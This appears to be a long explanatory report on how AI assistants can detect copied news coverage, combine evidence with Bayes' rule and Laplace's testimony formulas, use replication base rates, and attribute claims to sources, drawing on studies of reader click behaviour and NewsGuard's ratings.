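Counting every source exactly once can also be a mistake, because two reports from one source may not be complete copies. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, measured the cost of doing so in an artificial setting where the right answer was known. Two sources each gave three reports on a yes-or-no question, and each report had a 65% chance of being correct. The researchers varied how closely the errors in one source's reports were linked, from entirely separate errors to exact copies. They then calculated how much three agreeing reports from one source were worth:

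| Correlation between the reports' errors | Value of three agreeing reports, in independent reports |
|---|---|
| 0 (separate errors) | 3.0 |
| 0.3 | 1.7 |
| 0.6 | 1.3 |
| 1 (copies) | 1.0 |

When the prompt gave the strength of the link, two large models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, came within 0.001 of the correct probability in all but three of 5,952 answers. The smaller Claude Haiku 5.5 overcounted, giving three copies the weight of 2.9 independent reports.

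The researchers then told the models to count each source once. With exact copies, this removed nearly all of Haiku's error. But when the reports had separate errors, the instruction made Opus and Sol worse, because they followed it and discarded good evidence. Their expected Brier score rose by 0.044 (lower is better, and the best possible score was 0.133). A milder note, explaining that copies add nothing but different reports from one source may add something, did almost no harm but helped Haiku much less.

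An assistant reading the news is never told how strongly reports are linked. In a follow-up, the researchers described the link in words instead of numbers, and the share of answers within 0.001 of the correct probability fell from 100% to 32% for Opus and 44% for Sol. A margin of 0.001 is demanding, but the drop suggests that even the best models lose precision when they have to judge for themselves how closely reports are connected.

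Suppose one of the fourteen sites in the walking story had run the agency's text but also asked an outside sleep researcher to read the paper. Its account of what the study found would still be a copy, but it would add an independent opinion on whether the study supports the claim that walking improves sleep. An assistant should therefore work out what each outlet found for itself and count that only as evidence about the claim it bears on. If the assistant discarded the whole article as a duplicate, it would lose the researcher's opinion, which is the most useful part of the coverage.

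### How to detect copied text

The program that Metales and colleagues used to find copies relies on MinHash, a standard technique for comparing large numbers of documents:

1. Take the first 2,000 characters of each article and list every run of five consecutive words. These overlapping runs are *shingles*.
2. Define the similarity of two articles as the number of shingles they share divided by the number of different shingles in the two together.
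3. Run each article's shingles through 64 hash functions, which turn text into numbers that look random, and keep the smallest number from each. The chance that two articles have the same smallest number equals their similarity, so the share of matches among the 64 is an estimate of it.
4. Compare only those articles whose numbers partly match, because checking every pair among 200,000 articles would take about 20 billion comparisons.
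5. Link articles from different outlets when their estimated similarity is about 0.6 or more, and join linked articles into groups.

The sentence "The university says that walking improves sleep" has three shingles, each a run of five consecutive words. If an editor changes "improves" to "lengthens", only the first shingle stays the same. The two versions then share one of five distinct shingles, a similarity of 0.2. In a full article, changing one word alters at most five of several hundred shingles, so light editing barely lowers the similarity, but rewording every sentence changes nearly all of them.

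The tests supported this. The researchers edited 200 articles as a client newspaper might, removing the agency credit and the first line and cutting the last 30%. The program matched 92% of the edited articles to the originals, but it matched none of the versions that three language models had rewritten.

The researchers identified rewrites by comparing names and facts. A rewrite usually keeps the people, places, dates and figures of the original, while a reporter who covers the event separately usually reports new ones. The *novelty* of a later article is the share of its names, dates, figures and quotations that are missing from the earlier one. If a second story about walking contains ten such items and eight are in the agency's story, its novelty is 0.2. The program treats any article with a novelty below 0.4 as a copy.

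This test caught between 81% and 91% of the rewrites, depending on which model wrote them. It wrongly flagged one of 100 pairs that two of the researchers judged to be independent.

An assistant could use these tests to filter its search results, keeping one report from each group. This doesn't depend on the model acting on a note about shared sources. Metales and colleagues tested such a filter on real news articles into which they had inserted claims. With AI rewrites, the filter cut phi4's acceptance of false claims from 67% to 14%. With ordinary copies, it cut acceptance from 57% to 9%, but that result overstates how well the filter works, because the same program had picked out those copies.

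The filter also reduced acceptance of true claims, by 2 percentage points for phi4 and 10 for Llama 3.2. Repetition had also led Llama 3.2 to accept some true claims, and it stopped accepting them once the copies were removed.

### Where detection fails

Human rewriting is much harder to detect than AI rewriting. When journalists work from the same agency story or press release, they usually add names and figures of their own. Metales and colleagues had 63 such pairs, and the novelty test flagged only 17% of them. Typical novelty was 0.57 for these pairs and 0.68 for independent reports, too close for any threshold to separate them well. An assistant has to read the attributions instead. If two stories about walking both quote the university's statement, they share a source for whatever that statement covers, even if the rest of the text differs.

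Someone spreading a falsehood can imitate independent reporting by adding invented details. When phi4 rewrote articles to include made-up names, numbers and quotations, the filter became less effective, and phi4 as the judge still accepted 34% of the false claims. The novelty test also doesn't account for a story's meaning. "The minister confirmed the plan" and "the minister denied the plan" contain the same name, so the program could discard a denial as a copy of the original claim.

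One missed copy can do damage because it looks like a second source. If a program catches each copy 92% of the time and its misses are unrelated, it has a 57% chance (1 − 0.92¹⁰) of missing at least one copy out of ten. A mechanical two-source rule is therefore unreliable. In a simulation, Metales and colleagues accepted any claim that seemed to have two separate sources. They accepted 57% of copied falsehoods and every reworded one, and rejected half of the true claims because they had assumed that half of true claims have only one source. Many genuine scoops and nearly all new research findings start with only one source.

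Coordinated sources are the hardest case. If two outlets agree to publish the same falsehood and each writes its own story, there is no copying for the program to find. With the filter, phi4 accepted 61% of such claims, compared with 62% without it.

Evidence other than wording may better show whether one report copied another. Metales and colleagues suggest using agency credits, ownership records, publication times and shared errors, but have not tested them as a defence. Shared errors can be especially strong evidence of copying. Two reporters who each interviewed the same scientist would usually both get the name right, so if both stories misspell it in the same unusual way, one probably copied the other or both copied a third.

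## Working out how confident to be

An assistant that can't open the original source of a claim needs to estimate both how likely the relayed version is to match the source and how likely the claim is to be true. If it can open the source, it usually needs only the second estimate.

### Bayes' rule and the likelihood ratio

Bayes' rule states how evidence should change a probability. It is simplest with odds:

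odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The *likelihood ratio* is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. A ratio of 1 leaves the *prior* odds (the odds before the evidence) unchanged, a higher ratio raises them, and a lower one reduces them. The probability of a claim is its odds divided by one plus its odds, so odds of 4 become 4/5, or 80%.

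The Cardiff data on causal claims can serve as an example. Sumner and colleagues coded 261 news stories on observational research, of which 92 followed a press release that overstated the causal claim and 169 followed one that didn't. The causal claim was exaggerated in 81% of the first group and 18% of the second, or about 40% of all the stories. An assistant that knows only that a story covers an observational study should therefore start with a 40% probability that the story exaggerates, which is odds of about 0.67.

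Suppose the assistant then learns that the press release exaggerated. Among the exaggerated stories, 71% followed such a release, compared with 11.2% of the others. The likelihood ratio is about 6.3, which raises the odds that the story is exaggerated to 4.2 and the probability to 81%. If the release did not exaggerate, the ratio is about 0.33 and the probability falls to 18%.

These probabilities concern only whether the story matches the paper, not whether the paper is right. The rates help mainly when the assistant has the release and the paper but can't read the story, perhaps because of a paywall, or when a fact-checker has already examined the release. Otherwise, the assistant has to read the paper to tell whether the release exaggerated, and it can then compare the story with the paper directly instead of relying on the 81% rate. Even when the rates help, they are rough, with confidence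 intervals of 70% to 93% and 9% to 27%.

### Chains of relays

Suppose that a court has either upheld a ban or struck it down, and that news of the ruling passes through four relays. Each has a 90% chance of passing on what it received and otherwise reverses it. The chance that all four get it right is 0.9⁴, or 66%. But two reversals cancel out, so the last version is right a little more often:

0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8⁴ ≈ 0.70

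Suppose a yes-or-no claim passes through four relays, each with an independent 90% chance of repeating it correctly. The chance that the final report matches the original is (1 + 0.8⁴)/2, or about 70%, where 0.8 is each relay's chance of being right minus its chance of being wrong. The report's likelihood ratio is therefore 0.70/0.30, or about 2.4, compared with 9 after a single relay. If courts uphold one in five bans of a certain kind, a report that a court upheld a particular ban raises the probability that it did from 20% to 69% after one relay, but only to 37% after four.

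The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, in *On the Probability of Testimonies*, a chapter of an 1820 treatise, solved the problem for any number of possible answers. If *n* answers are equally likely at the outset and each of *r* witnesses is truthful with probability *p*, the chance that the last one names the right answer is

1/*n* + ((*n* − 1)/*n*) × ((*np* − 1)/(*n* − 1))ʳ

With two possible answers, this is the formula for the court ruling. With very many, which is closer to the case of a death toll, it becomes *p*ʳ, because a second error would hardly ever restore the original answer. As the chain grows, the probability falls towards 1/*n*, its value before anyone testified. In *A Philosophical Essay on Probabilities*, Laplace calculates that after twenty successive witnesses, each right nine times in ten, the chance that the claim is true is less than one in eight. He compares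 the loss to light fading through panes of glass. For a yes-or-no claim, the same twenty witnesses would leave a probability of 51%.

Several of these assumptions fail for news. Errors tend to make claims stronger, so a second error is more likely to add to the first than to cancel it. In the Cardiff data, though, 19% of the stories that followed an exaggerated press release did not exaggerate, perhaps because the journalist had read the paper. An aggregator that has seen only wire copy has little chance of undoing the press office's changes. If relaying a claim only ever strengthens it, a cautious claim at the end of the chain must have started out cautious, but a strong one could have started out either way.

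News outlets also sometimes check a claim before repeating it. If a newsroom phones the court clerk to confirm a claim, its report no longer depends on earlier ones, so their errors no longer matter. The assistant should count relays only from the last outlet that checked.

A claim can be true even if someone altered it in passing it on. If there is a 60% chance that a news story matches the study, a 50% chance that the study's claim is right and a 20% chance that an altered version would be right, the story's claim has a probability of 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.2, or 38%. Giving 60% as the confidence in the claim would seriously overstate how likely it is to be true.

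### Three reports or one

A claim with a prior probability of 20% has odds of 1 to 4. If a newsroom reports it, and such a report is six times as likely when the claim is true as when it is false, the odds rise to 6 to 4, a probability of 60%.

Two more sites then copy the story. They would have copied it whether or not it was true, so each copy has a likelihood ratio of 1 and the probability stays at 60%. *Provenance-Aware Belief Updating in Human-AI Feedback Loops* (2026) derives the same result for sources whose reliability is itself uncertain. An assistant that treats the copies as independent reports, as some models did in the tests by Metales and colleagues, multiplies the odds by six three times and gets 216 to 4, a probability of 98%.

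Most real cases fall in between. The model of linked errors that Shao and colleagues used can be rerun with reports that are right six times in seven, which gives each one a likelihood ratio of 6:

| Correlation between the reports' errors | Combined likelihood ratio of three agreeing reports | Probability of the claim |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 216 | 98% |
| 0.3 | 16 | 80% |
| 0.6 | 8.8 | 69% |
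| 1 (copies) | 6 | 60% |

Even a correlation of 0.3 removes nearly half of the gain from the two extra reports. Three reporters who each interview a different official at the same ministry have worked separately, but if the ministry's figures are wrong, all three will be wrong.

Agreement on details can be much stronger evidence than agreement on yes or no. Laplace considers two witnesses who name the same number, one who tells the truth nine times in ten and another who does so seven times in ten. If there are only two possible numbers, the chance that they are right is 21/22. With a hundred, it is 2079/2080, because two liars would seldom pick the same wrong number. Laplace adds that the probability is much lower if the witnesses could have heard each other. Two reporters who separately arrive at a toll of 317 strongly support each other, but a report that copied the figure from another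 adds no evidence. The assistant has to determine whether the reports are independent before it gives any weight to an exact match.

### Surprising claims

The prior matters most when a claim is surprising. In *Concerning the Probabilities of Testimonies*, a chapter of the essay, Laplace imagines a witness who tells the truth nine times in ten. If an urn holds 1,000 numbered tickets and the witness says number 79 was drawn, the chance that it was is 90%. If the urn holds 999 black balls and one white ball and the witness says the white ball was drawn, the chance that it was is under 1%.

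The prior odds are 1 to 999 in both cases, but the likelihood ratio is almost 9,000 for the ticket and only 9 for the ball. A witness who lies about the ticket has 999 wrong numbers to choose from and would rarely pick 79, whereas a witness who lies about a black ball can only say "white". Similarly, an exact football score is believable even though any particular score was unlikely, because few errors would have produced it. An exaggerating headline writer could easily produce a cure for insomnia, so the headline does little to offset the claim's low prior.

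Laplace was answering writers who thought a good witness deserves the same belief whether the event is ordinary or extraordinary, and he criticised John Locke for making an exception of miracles in this way. The calculation shows how to use the prior, but people can still disagree about what the prior is. After a report with a likelihood ratio of 6, someone who began at 20% should reach 60%, while someone who began at 1% should reach 6%.

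Language models may give the prior too little weight. Kawada and Kellis gave models a suggested answer to arithmetic problems and measured how much the models' initial odds affected the final answer. Bayes' rule requires a weight of 1, but the measured weights ranged from 0.20 to 0.65. The weight is an exponent on the prior odds, so a lower weight would move prior odds of 1/4 closer to even, and a report with a likelihood ratio of 6 would then lead to a probability of 71% to 82% instead of 60%. Arithmetic is very different from news, so this result is a reason to test assistants for the fault but doesn't prove that they have it.

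### How often origins are right

An assistant can start judging a claim's origin by looking at how often claims from similar origins have held up. For published research, the most direct evidence comes from replications, which repeat a study with new data. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (Tyner, Abatayo and colleagues, 2026) tried to replicate 274 positive findings from 164 papers. By the usual standard of a statistically significant result in the same direction, 49% of the papers replicated. The median effect, expressed as a correlation, was 0.25 in the original studies and 0.10 in the replications.

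Success rates ranged from 29% to 75% across thirteen ways of judging replication, and an effect may be real but smaller than first reported, so it doesn't follow that half of the original findings were false. *Estimating the Replicability of Sports and Exercise Science Research* (Murphy, Caldwell and colleagues, 2025) found that 7 of 25 studies (28%) replicated. Its test was stricter because it also required the size of the effect to be compatible with the original, and 25 studies is a small sample.

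Predicting which findings will replicate is difficult. The Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026) summarises the programme that included Tyner and colleagues' work. Two groups of people predicted replication outcomes with 76% and 78% success, but none of the three automated methods was consistently effective. The programme began in 2019, so current language models might do better. Until someone shows that they do, an assistant should keep its confidence close to the base rate.

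Observational studies also raise the question of whether a randomised trial would have found the same thing. Stadelmaier, Bantle and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating agreement between individual nutrition randomised controlled trials and cohort studies*, matched trials with observational studies of nearly the same question. Across 54 pairs, the average results agreed almost perfectly, but the two studies pointed in the same direction in only 32 pairs and differed clearly in nine. Overestimates and underestimates cancelled out in the average, which doesn't help a reader who has only one study. Some of the pairs that disagreed on direction probably involved effects close to zero.

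Observational studies agree with trials more often when researchers design them to imitate a particular trial. In *Concordance between target trial emulation and randomised controlled trials*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026) found that 79% of 106 such studies agreed with their trial, allowing for chance, as did 87% of those that imitated it closely. But nearly all the studies concerned drugs, and the review excluded lifestyle changes such as walking.

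Preprints, which are papers posted before peer review, deserve less extra doubt than their reputation suggests. Sommer, Sunder-Plassmann and colleagues (2023), in *Full publication of preprint articles in prevention research*, followed 329 preprints. Within a year, 161 had appeared in a journal, and the substance of the conclusion had changed in only five of those. *Comparison of Preprint Postings of Randomized Clinical Trials on COVID-19* reports a changed conclusion in 2 of 119 trials, though more than half differed substantially in some other way, such as the results for the main outcome. Neither figure covers preprints that never reached a journal, which are probably weaker on average.

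Companies often mislead by leaving things out. When the US drug regulator, the FDA, declines to approve a drug, it sends the company a letter giving its reasons. FDA researchers found in 2015 that companies' announcements omitted 85% of the agency's concerns about safety and efficacy. Pharmacy Times (2025) adds that seven of the letters reported higher death rates among treated patients, and only one of the matching press releases mentioned this. The FDA publicised the 85% to promote its decision to publish such letters, but the underlying counts support the figure.

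If a company that has a problem discloses it only 15% of the time, its silence is 0.85 times as likely when there is a problem as when there isn't (a likelihood ratio of 0.85). An assistant that reads an upbeat announcement that mentions no problems should therefore only slightly lower its estimate of the chance that the company is hiding one.

There seems to be no comparable count for officials with an interest in a claim, but Laplace shows how to reason about them. If the witness who announced ticket 79 had bet on it, and would name it in one lie out of nine instead of one out of 999, the probability that 79 came out drops from 90% to 7.5%. When a minister would announce that a policy had worked whether or not it had, the announcement has a likelihood ratio close to 1. An admission that the policy failed has a much higher one, since few ministers would say so if it were false.

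### Calculation or coarse grades

Most of these inputs are guesses. In the three-report example, if the prior could be anywhere from 10% to 30% and the likelihood ratio from 3 to 10, the probability after a single report is between 25% and 81%. That range is wide, but Laplace thought a well-made approximation "always preferable to the most specious reasonings", though he conceded that a witness's motives and likely mistakes are very hard to put into a formula.

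The alternative is to use a few coarse grades. Medical reviewers often use GRADE, which rates the certainty of evidence as high, moderate, low or very low. *Walking and subjective sleep quality in adults* (Kong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives both a probability and a grade. It pools 21 randomised trials with 1,707 participants and calculates a 99.97% probability that walking improves sleep by enough to matter. It also rates the certainty of the evidence as very low.

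The grade is a better guide than the 99.97%, which would make a reader who saw only that figure far too confident. The calculation takes the trials' results largely at face value, but the participants knew whether they were in the walking group and rated their own sleep. The results also varied widely, and trials with disappointing results may have gone unpublished. None of the 21 trials had a low risk of bias.

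Grades such as "weak" and "moderate" come with no rule for combining evidence. An assistant with three "weak" reports might upgrade them to "moderate" without noticing that they are copies of the same report. If it used arithmetic instead, it would at least have to decide how many reports to count.

The Brier score's penalty grows with the square of the error in the stated probability. Rounding to the nearest of 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% adds at most 0.01 to the expected score, while stating 98% for the copied claim, when 60% was right, adds about 0.14. So an assistant should calculate to avoid large mistakes, such as counting copies as independent reports or ignoring a motive, and then round the result. Rare dangers are an exception, because rounding would report both a 1 in 20 risk and a 1 in 10,000 risk as 10%.

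### The walking claim

The assistant has compared the headline about evening walks with the abstract, so it can say, without giving a probability, that the headline goes beyond the study. Whether walking improves sleep is still uncertain.

The pooled trials are a better starting point than the new study. Given their results and weaknesses, a prior between 50% and 75% that walking helps seems reasonable, though a sleep researcher might choose differently. The new study adds little because it is observational. Suppose such a study would find longer sleep among walkers 80% of the time if walking helps and 40% to 60% of the time if it doesn't. The likelihood ratio is then between 1.3 and 2, which raises the probability to between 57% and 86%. The fourteen copies of the agency's story don't change that range.

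The assistant could therefore put the chance that regular walking improves sleep at roughly 55% to 85%. The headline's claim that "an evening walk cures insomnia" is far less likely, and anything above 5% would be hard to defend. The trials measured average improvement, which falls well short of a cure, and Kong and colleagues did not analyse what time of day people walked.

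## Telling the reader where a claim comes from

After tracing a claim, an assistant usually knows more about the sources it passed through than a reader wants to hear. It has to decide which sources to name, which verb to use for what they said, and whether to put the attribution in the sentence or behind a link. Much of the relevant research on readers concerns search engines and social media, so its results may not fully apply to AI assistants.

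### Which party to name

The assistant should normally name the original source of a claim, because the evidence is there. If a newspaper reports the death toll from a ferry accident, for example, "according to the coastguard" helps a reader judge the figure more than the newspaper's name does.

Naming an outlet that only relayed a claim also encourages the reader to judge the claim by the outlet's reputation. *Lateral reading and monetary incentives to spot disinformation about science* describes an experiment that included two similarly worded posts about the same scientific article, one from BBC News and one from the Daily Mail. Participants judged the BBC's post correctly 91% of the time and the Daily Mail's 77% of the time.

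The assistant should name the outlet instead when the outlet's own reporters gathered the information, or when the assistant couldn't open the origin.

Naming a source is useful only if the reader knows who is behind the name. Novaknown recounts that during Alaska's 2026 Senate race, a site called The Alaska Navigator belonged to One Nation, a Republican-aligned group. The site's name sounds like a local newspaper's, so an assistant citing it should add "a site run by the Republican-aligned group One Nation". The assistant should also make clear who the people it quotes are. According to the *News Integrity in AI Assistants Toolkit*, Perplexity answered a question about why Volodymyr Zelensky doesn't wear suits by quoting a "commentator" who was a cousin of US Vice President JD Vance.

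Naming the whole chain would let a reader retrace the assistant's steps, but few people would finish a sentence that began "According to an aggregator's summary of a news agency's story about a university's press release about a study". Most relays also leave the claim unchanged, so the answer could omit all fourteen sites that ran the walking story without loss.

The assistant could instead name only the intermediary most likely to have distorted the claim. This makes sense when the assistant can't trace the claim any further back, as when a story rests entirely on a company's press release. Once the assistant has read the original source, it needs to mention the intermediary only if the user has seen that version and needs to know why the answer differs. The full chain of sources can go in an expandable note or wait until the user asks.

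### Which verb to use

News writers treat "says" as the neutral verb. Most alternatives also convey an opinion about the claim, so an assistant that varies its verbs for style will express opinions by accident.

| Verb | What it implies | When to use it |
|---|---|---|
| says, according to | Somebody made the claim. | By default |
| claims | The writer has doubts. | Rarely, and with the reason for the doubt |
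| found | An investigation produced this result. | For what a study measured, but not for its authors' interpretation |
| confirmed | The claim is true, and the speaker was in a position to know. | When someone with their own knowledge backs an earlier report |
| admitted | The claim is true, and the speaker would rather it weren't. | When someone concedes a fault |

"Found" is particularly easy to misuse when reporting research. The walking study found that evening walkers slept longer. If an assistant writes that it "found that walking improves sleep", the verb makes an interpretation that the study couldn't test sound like a measurement. "Confirmed" is just as easy to misuse with companies, since a company that repeats its own announcement hasn't confirmed anything.

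Mixing reporting verbs can also favour one side of a dispute. "The union claims the plant is unsafe, but the company says it passed inspection" casts doubt on the union alone. Using "says" for both removes the slant. If the assistant has seen the inspection report, it can state what the report contains.

### How often readers open links

A link takes up little space and lets a reader check the claim, but few readers use it. Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026) analysed the web browsing of 900 US adults in March 2025 in *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*. About 18% of the panel's Google searches produced an AI Overview, and people clicked on a source cited in the overview in about 1% of visits to those pages. They clicked on ordinary search results in 8% of visits when there was an overview and 15% when there wasn't, and this difference remained after the researchers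 allowed for the type of query.

The click rate for news questions could be higher than 1%. The researchers counted clicks on only the first three cited sources and included searches on every subject, many of which give readers no reason to check a source. They also collected the overviews in April, so some panelists may have seen a different overview or none.

People say they click much more often than this. Reeves (2026), in *Unreliable AI answers are ‘good enough’ for most users of platforms*, reports on an Ipsos survey of 1,000 people commissioned by the Association of Online Publishers (AOP), a UK trade body. In it, 26% of ChatGPT users said they would click on at least one media link in an answer, as did 34% of people shown a Google search with an AI Overview. The survey and browsing data cover different countries and count different links, but a gap this wide suggests that people overestimate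 how often they check sources.

Even people whose task calls for checking seldom open sources. Ouyang and Narechania (2026), in *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, asked 12 students to judge the accuracy of answers from nine chatbots. The students hovered over or clicked on fewer than a quarter of the references on every system. The rates were highest for ChatGPT, at about 22% for hovering and 12% for clicking. The students' satisfaction still mostly stayed above 4 out of 5. The sample is very small and the systems date from July 2025, but the instruction to judge accuracy should have encouraged checking.

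The design of citations makes some difference. In *Seeing to Think?* (2026), people wrote essays with an assistant that displayed its citations in one of several ways. When the citations were collapsed, the assistant showed about 26, and participants clicked to open them about four times on average. All nine chatbots in Ouyang and Narechania's study put references inside the text, and seven let readers hover over a source to preview it. A preview is a good place for the origin's name and date, because people hovered more often than they clicked.

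Few readers click on source links, but participants in *When Should I Trust This?* (2026) considered sources useful and sometimes crucial. Several had come across invented or inaccessible links and doubted that AI systems could reliably provide real ones. An assistant should still link its claims, both for the few readers who check and so that sourcing errors can be caught. But it should write each sentence for someone who will never open the link. In NewsGuard's audit of election answers, 7.7% named a partisan site as the only source in the text and left any other sources to links, so someone who read only the text would see no other source named.

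### Whether readers remember the source

Attribution can also fail because readers forget it. Kalogeropoulos and Newman of the Reuters Institute asked people in the UK about news stories they had recently viewed. About four in five could name the outlet if they had gone to it directly, but fewer than half could if they had arrived through social media or a search engine. An assistant puts even more distance between the reader and the outlet, so recall may well be worse.

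Forgetting a claim's source matters most when the source was the reason to doubt the claim. In a 1951 experiment, the psychologists Carl Hovland and Walter Weiss gave students articles that they attributed to either trustworthy or untrustworthy sources. At first, the trustworthy sources changed far more opinions. Four weeks later the difference had gone, partly because more students had come to agree with the untrustworthy sources. Psychologists call this delayed gain the *sleeper effect*. The usual explanation is that people still remember a message after they stop connecting it with its source.

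The effect doesn't always appear. Kumkale and Albarracín combined the available experiments in 2004 and found that it was stronger when people learned the reason for doubt after reading the message. An assistant should therefore put a doubtful source at the start of the sentence. If the sentence opens with "A site that copies *Le Point*'s branding says that", the reader knows the source is doubtful before reading the claim.

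Putting the source first may not be enough if the reader forgets the source within weeks. When the assistant has evidence that a claim is false, it should also say what is true, so the reader can remember that instead.

### What a news brand's name does to trust

The AOP survey also found that trust in an AI answer rose with trust in the cited source. Reeves (2026), in *New research reveals AI answers only as trusted as the newsbrands*, reports that trust in the answer was over 90% when people completely trusted the source, around 25% when they neither trusted nor distrusted it, and around 10% when they completely distrusted it.

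The AOP represents publishers who want more from AI companies in return for their journalism, and these figures support their case. The figures also show only a correlation, which could arise partly because some people are more trusting of both news brands and AI answers. But the experiment with the BBC and Daily Mail posts supports the same conclusion, and both posts were based on the same research.

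A trusted name also discourages checking. In the Ipsos survey, around a third of people felt no need to click through when they completely trusted the source, as did the same share when they completely distrusted it. In the experiment with the BBC's post, some participants saw a pop-up encouraging them to look up what others say about a source. When they trusted the source, 6.7% did so or used a related technique, compared with 20% when they didn't know it.

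These habits are reasonable if the named outlet really did the reporting. But assistants sometimes credit the wrong outlet, and a respected name makes the mistake more convincing and less likely to be noticed. The outlet suffers too. BBC and Ipsos' *Trusted News*, based on a survey of 2,000 UK adults in May 2025, warns that people who see errors in AI summaries blame the news provider as well as the AI developer. The BBC has an obvious interest in that finding, but readers probably wouldn't know which of the two had made the mistake.

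### What reliability labels do

Readers could learn about an unfamiliar outlet from a label. Since May 2026, NewsGuard's browser extension has labeled each source that ChatGPT or Gemini cites, showing subscribers a score out of 100 and a link to the reasons for it. NewsGuard (2026) describes a ChatGPT answer on Ukrainian border crossings that cited TASS, the Russian state news agency, which has a score of 15 and a warning to "proceed with maximum caution".

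Such labels can change what people believe about a single headline. In an experiment in *The persuasive effects of social cues and source effects on misinformation susceptibility*, people judged true headlines more reliable when told the outlet had high credibility than when told it had low credibility. The gap was very large, at 1.29 standard deviations. The experiment had no neutral description for comparison, so the gap could come from the favorable description, the unfavorable one or both.

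The review *Determinants of individuals’ belief in fake news* reports that in an experiment by Kim, Moravec and Dennis, low ratings made headlines less believable, but high ratings didn't make them more believable. The Ipsos figures suggest the opposite, since trust in an answer rose steeply between a neutral source and a trusted one. But a brand people have known for years differs from a score they have just seen, and the headlines in the experiment were all about abortion, on which many readers had already made up their minds.

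The best test of labels in everyday use found little effect. In *News credibility labels have limited average effects on news diet quality*, Aslett, Guess and colleagues (2022) paid a random half of their US participants to install NewsGuard's extension in mid-2020. The extension then labelled search results and social media feeds, and 80% of those assigned to install it still had it several weeks later. The labels produced no detectable change in the quality of the news people read, their belief in popular false stories, or their trust in the media. The study was large enough to rule out even small effects.

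One reason is that most people had little to change. Over 65% of those whose browsing the researchers tracked had visited no unreliable news sites in the weeks before the trial. Among the tenth who read the least reliable news, the average reliability score of what they read rose by 5.4% during the trial and 8.6% in the two weeks after the free labels ended. The researchers hadn't planned that comparison, so it needs repeating.

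Source labels could work better in chatbots than on search pages. On a search page the reader chooses which result to open, but a chatbot has already used the source by the time the reader sees its score, so the label bears directly on whether to believe the answer. Nobody seems to have published a trial of this.

A label also rates the outlet, so it can mislead readers about a particular claim. If all fourteen sites that ran the walking story had high scores, the labels would make an exaggerated press release look well supported. A low score for TASS could make readers doubt its report of what the Kremlin said yesterday, even though TASS is a good source for that.

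### Who should rate outlets

NewsGuard profits from the problem that its audits describe. It charges $4.95 a month for its extension and licenses its ratings to other businesses. In June, NewsGuard (2026) also launched a $6-a-month news chatbot that draws only on about 12,000 sources the company rates as reliable. NewsGuard said in the launch announcement that leading AI models spread false claims on controversial topics 35% of the time, but its May announcement had put the rate at 28.79%. The figures may come from different audits, but the higher one appeared in an advertisement for NewsGuard's own chatbot, which competes with those models.

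NewsGuard's chatbot adds another conflict of interest. The company promises half of the chatbot's revenue to the publishers the chatbot cites, so a rating now helps determine whether an outlet can earn money from the company that rated it.

Some US officials object to the ratings for a different reason. Brendan Carr, who chairs the Federal Communications Commission, accused NewsGuard in 2024 of belonging to a "censorship cartel". Andrew Ferguson, now chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), said NewsGuard had led advertising boycotts to censor conservative and independent media. In May 2025 the FTC demanded the company's records back to 2018, including those on its methods and customers.

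NewsGuard called the demand retaliation for its journalism and sued in February 2026. Its complaint (NewsGuard, 2026) quotes the Supreme Court's view that it is not the government's job to decide "what counts as the right balance of private expression". The company says it applies nine apolitical criteria. In *Order Denying Petition to Quash Civil Investigative Demand*, Ferguson replied that the FTC was investigating whether advertisers and agencies had illegally coordinated boycotts using such ratings, and that NewsGuard was one of 17 organisations with outstanding demands.

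The FTC dropped the demand in April 2026, saying that a settlement with three advertising companies had made it unnecessary. The U.S. Press Freedom Tracker's *FTC demands records from NewsGuard about its media ratings* reports that the settlement stops those companies from steering advertising based on an outlet's accuracy or journalistic standards unless an advertiser asks them to. A judge declined to block the FTC's measures because NewsGuard hadn't shown irreparable harm. NewsGuard appealed, and Law360's *DC Circ. Probes NewsGuard Over Harm From FTC Orders* reports that the appeals judges also questioned its lawyer about harm.

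None of this shows whether NewsGuard's ratings are fair. According to Aslett and colleagues, in 2020 it rated CNN and Fox News as reliable, and the left-wing Daily Kos and the right-wing Gateway Pundit as unreliable. Four examples can't rule out bias across 35,000 sources, but they don't fit the charge that NewsGuard simply marks down conservatives.

An assistant can avoid much of the dispute by giving facts about a source instead of a score. "TASS, which the Russian government owns" is short, easy to check and relevant to the claim. The assistant's choice of facts can also be biased, but a reader can see and challenge that choice more easily than a score of 15.

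### Whether to attribute everything

Some people think an assistant should attribute every claim it relays. An assistant has no reporters, so everything it knows about the news is secondhand, and stating a claim without attribution hides this. A rule without exceptions is also easy to check, and it would prevent attribution drift. Most importantly, assistants can be wrong about what is settled. In May 2025, ChatGPT told a Finnish broadcaster that Francis was the current pope, although he had died in April and the source ChatGPT cited named his successor, Leo XIV.

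The opposing view is that attributing settled facts makes them sound doubtful. Readers assume a writer has a reason for adding words, so "According to NATO, Sweden is a member of NATO" suggests somebody disagrees. Wikipedia's neutrality policy, which reflects this view, is that editors should state uncontested facts from reliable sources without attribution. Readers may also stop noticing the attributions that matter if every sentence has one.

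Attribution can also become an excuse for repeating false claims. "Pro-Russian sites say that thousands of Ukrainian soldiers stayed in France illegally" is accurate, but it still spreads the falsehood. Courts in many countries generally hold people responsible for repeating a defamatory claim even if they name who said it first. An assistant that knows a claim is false should say so, even when it attributes the claim to someone else.

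The two sides disagree less about links than about whether to name the source in the sentence when a factual claim seems well established. When the Dutch broadcaster NOS asked whether Türkiye was in the EU, Gemini replied that the answer was so widely known that it didn't need a link. A link would not have burdened the reader or cast doubt on the answer. The toolkit calls for sources for all key claims, but for attribution in the text mainly when a statement is an opinion.

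An experiment could largely settle which claims assistants should attribute. Researchers would give people the same news answers with every claim attributed, only contested claims attributed, or no claims attributed. The answers would mix settled facts, disputed claims and falsehoods. The researchers would measure belief in each claim immediately and a month later. They would also need to know how often assistants mistake a false claim for a settled one.

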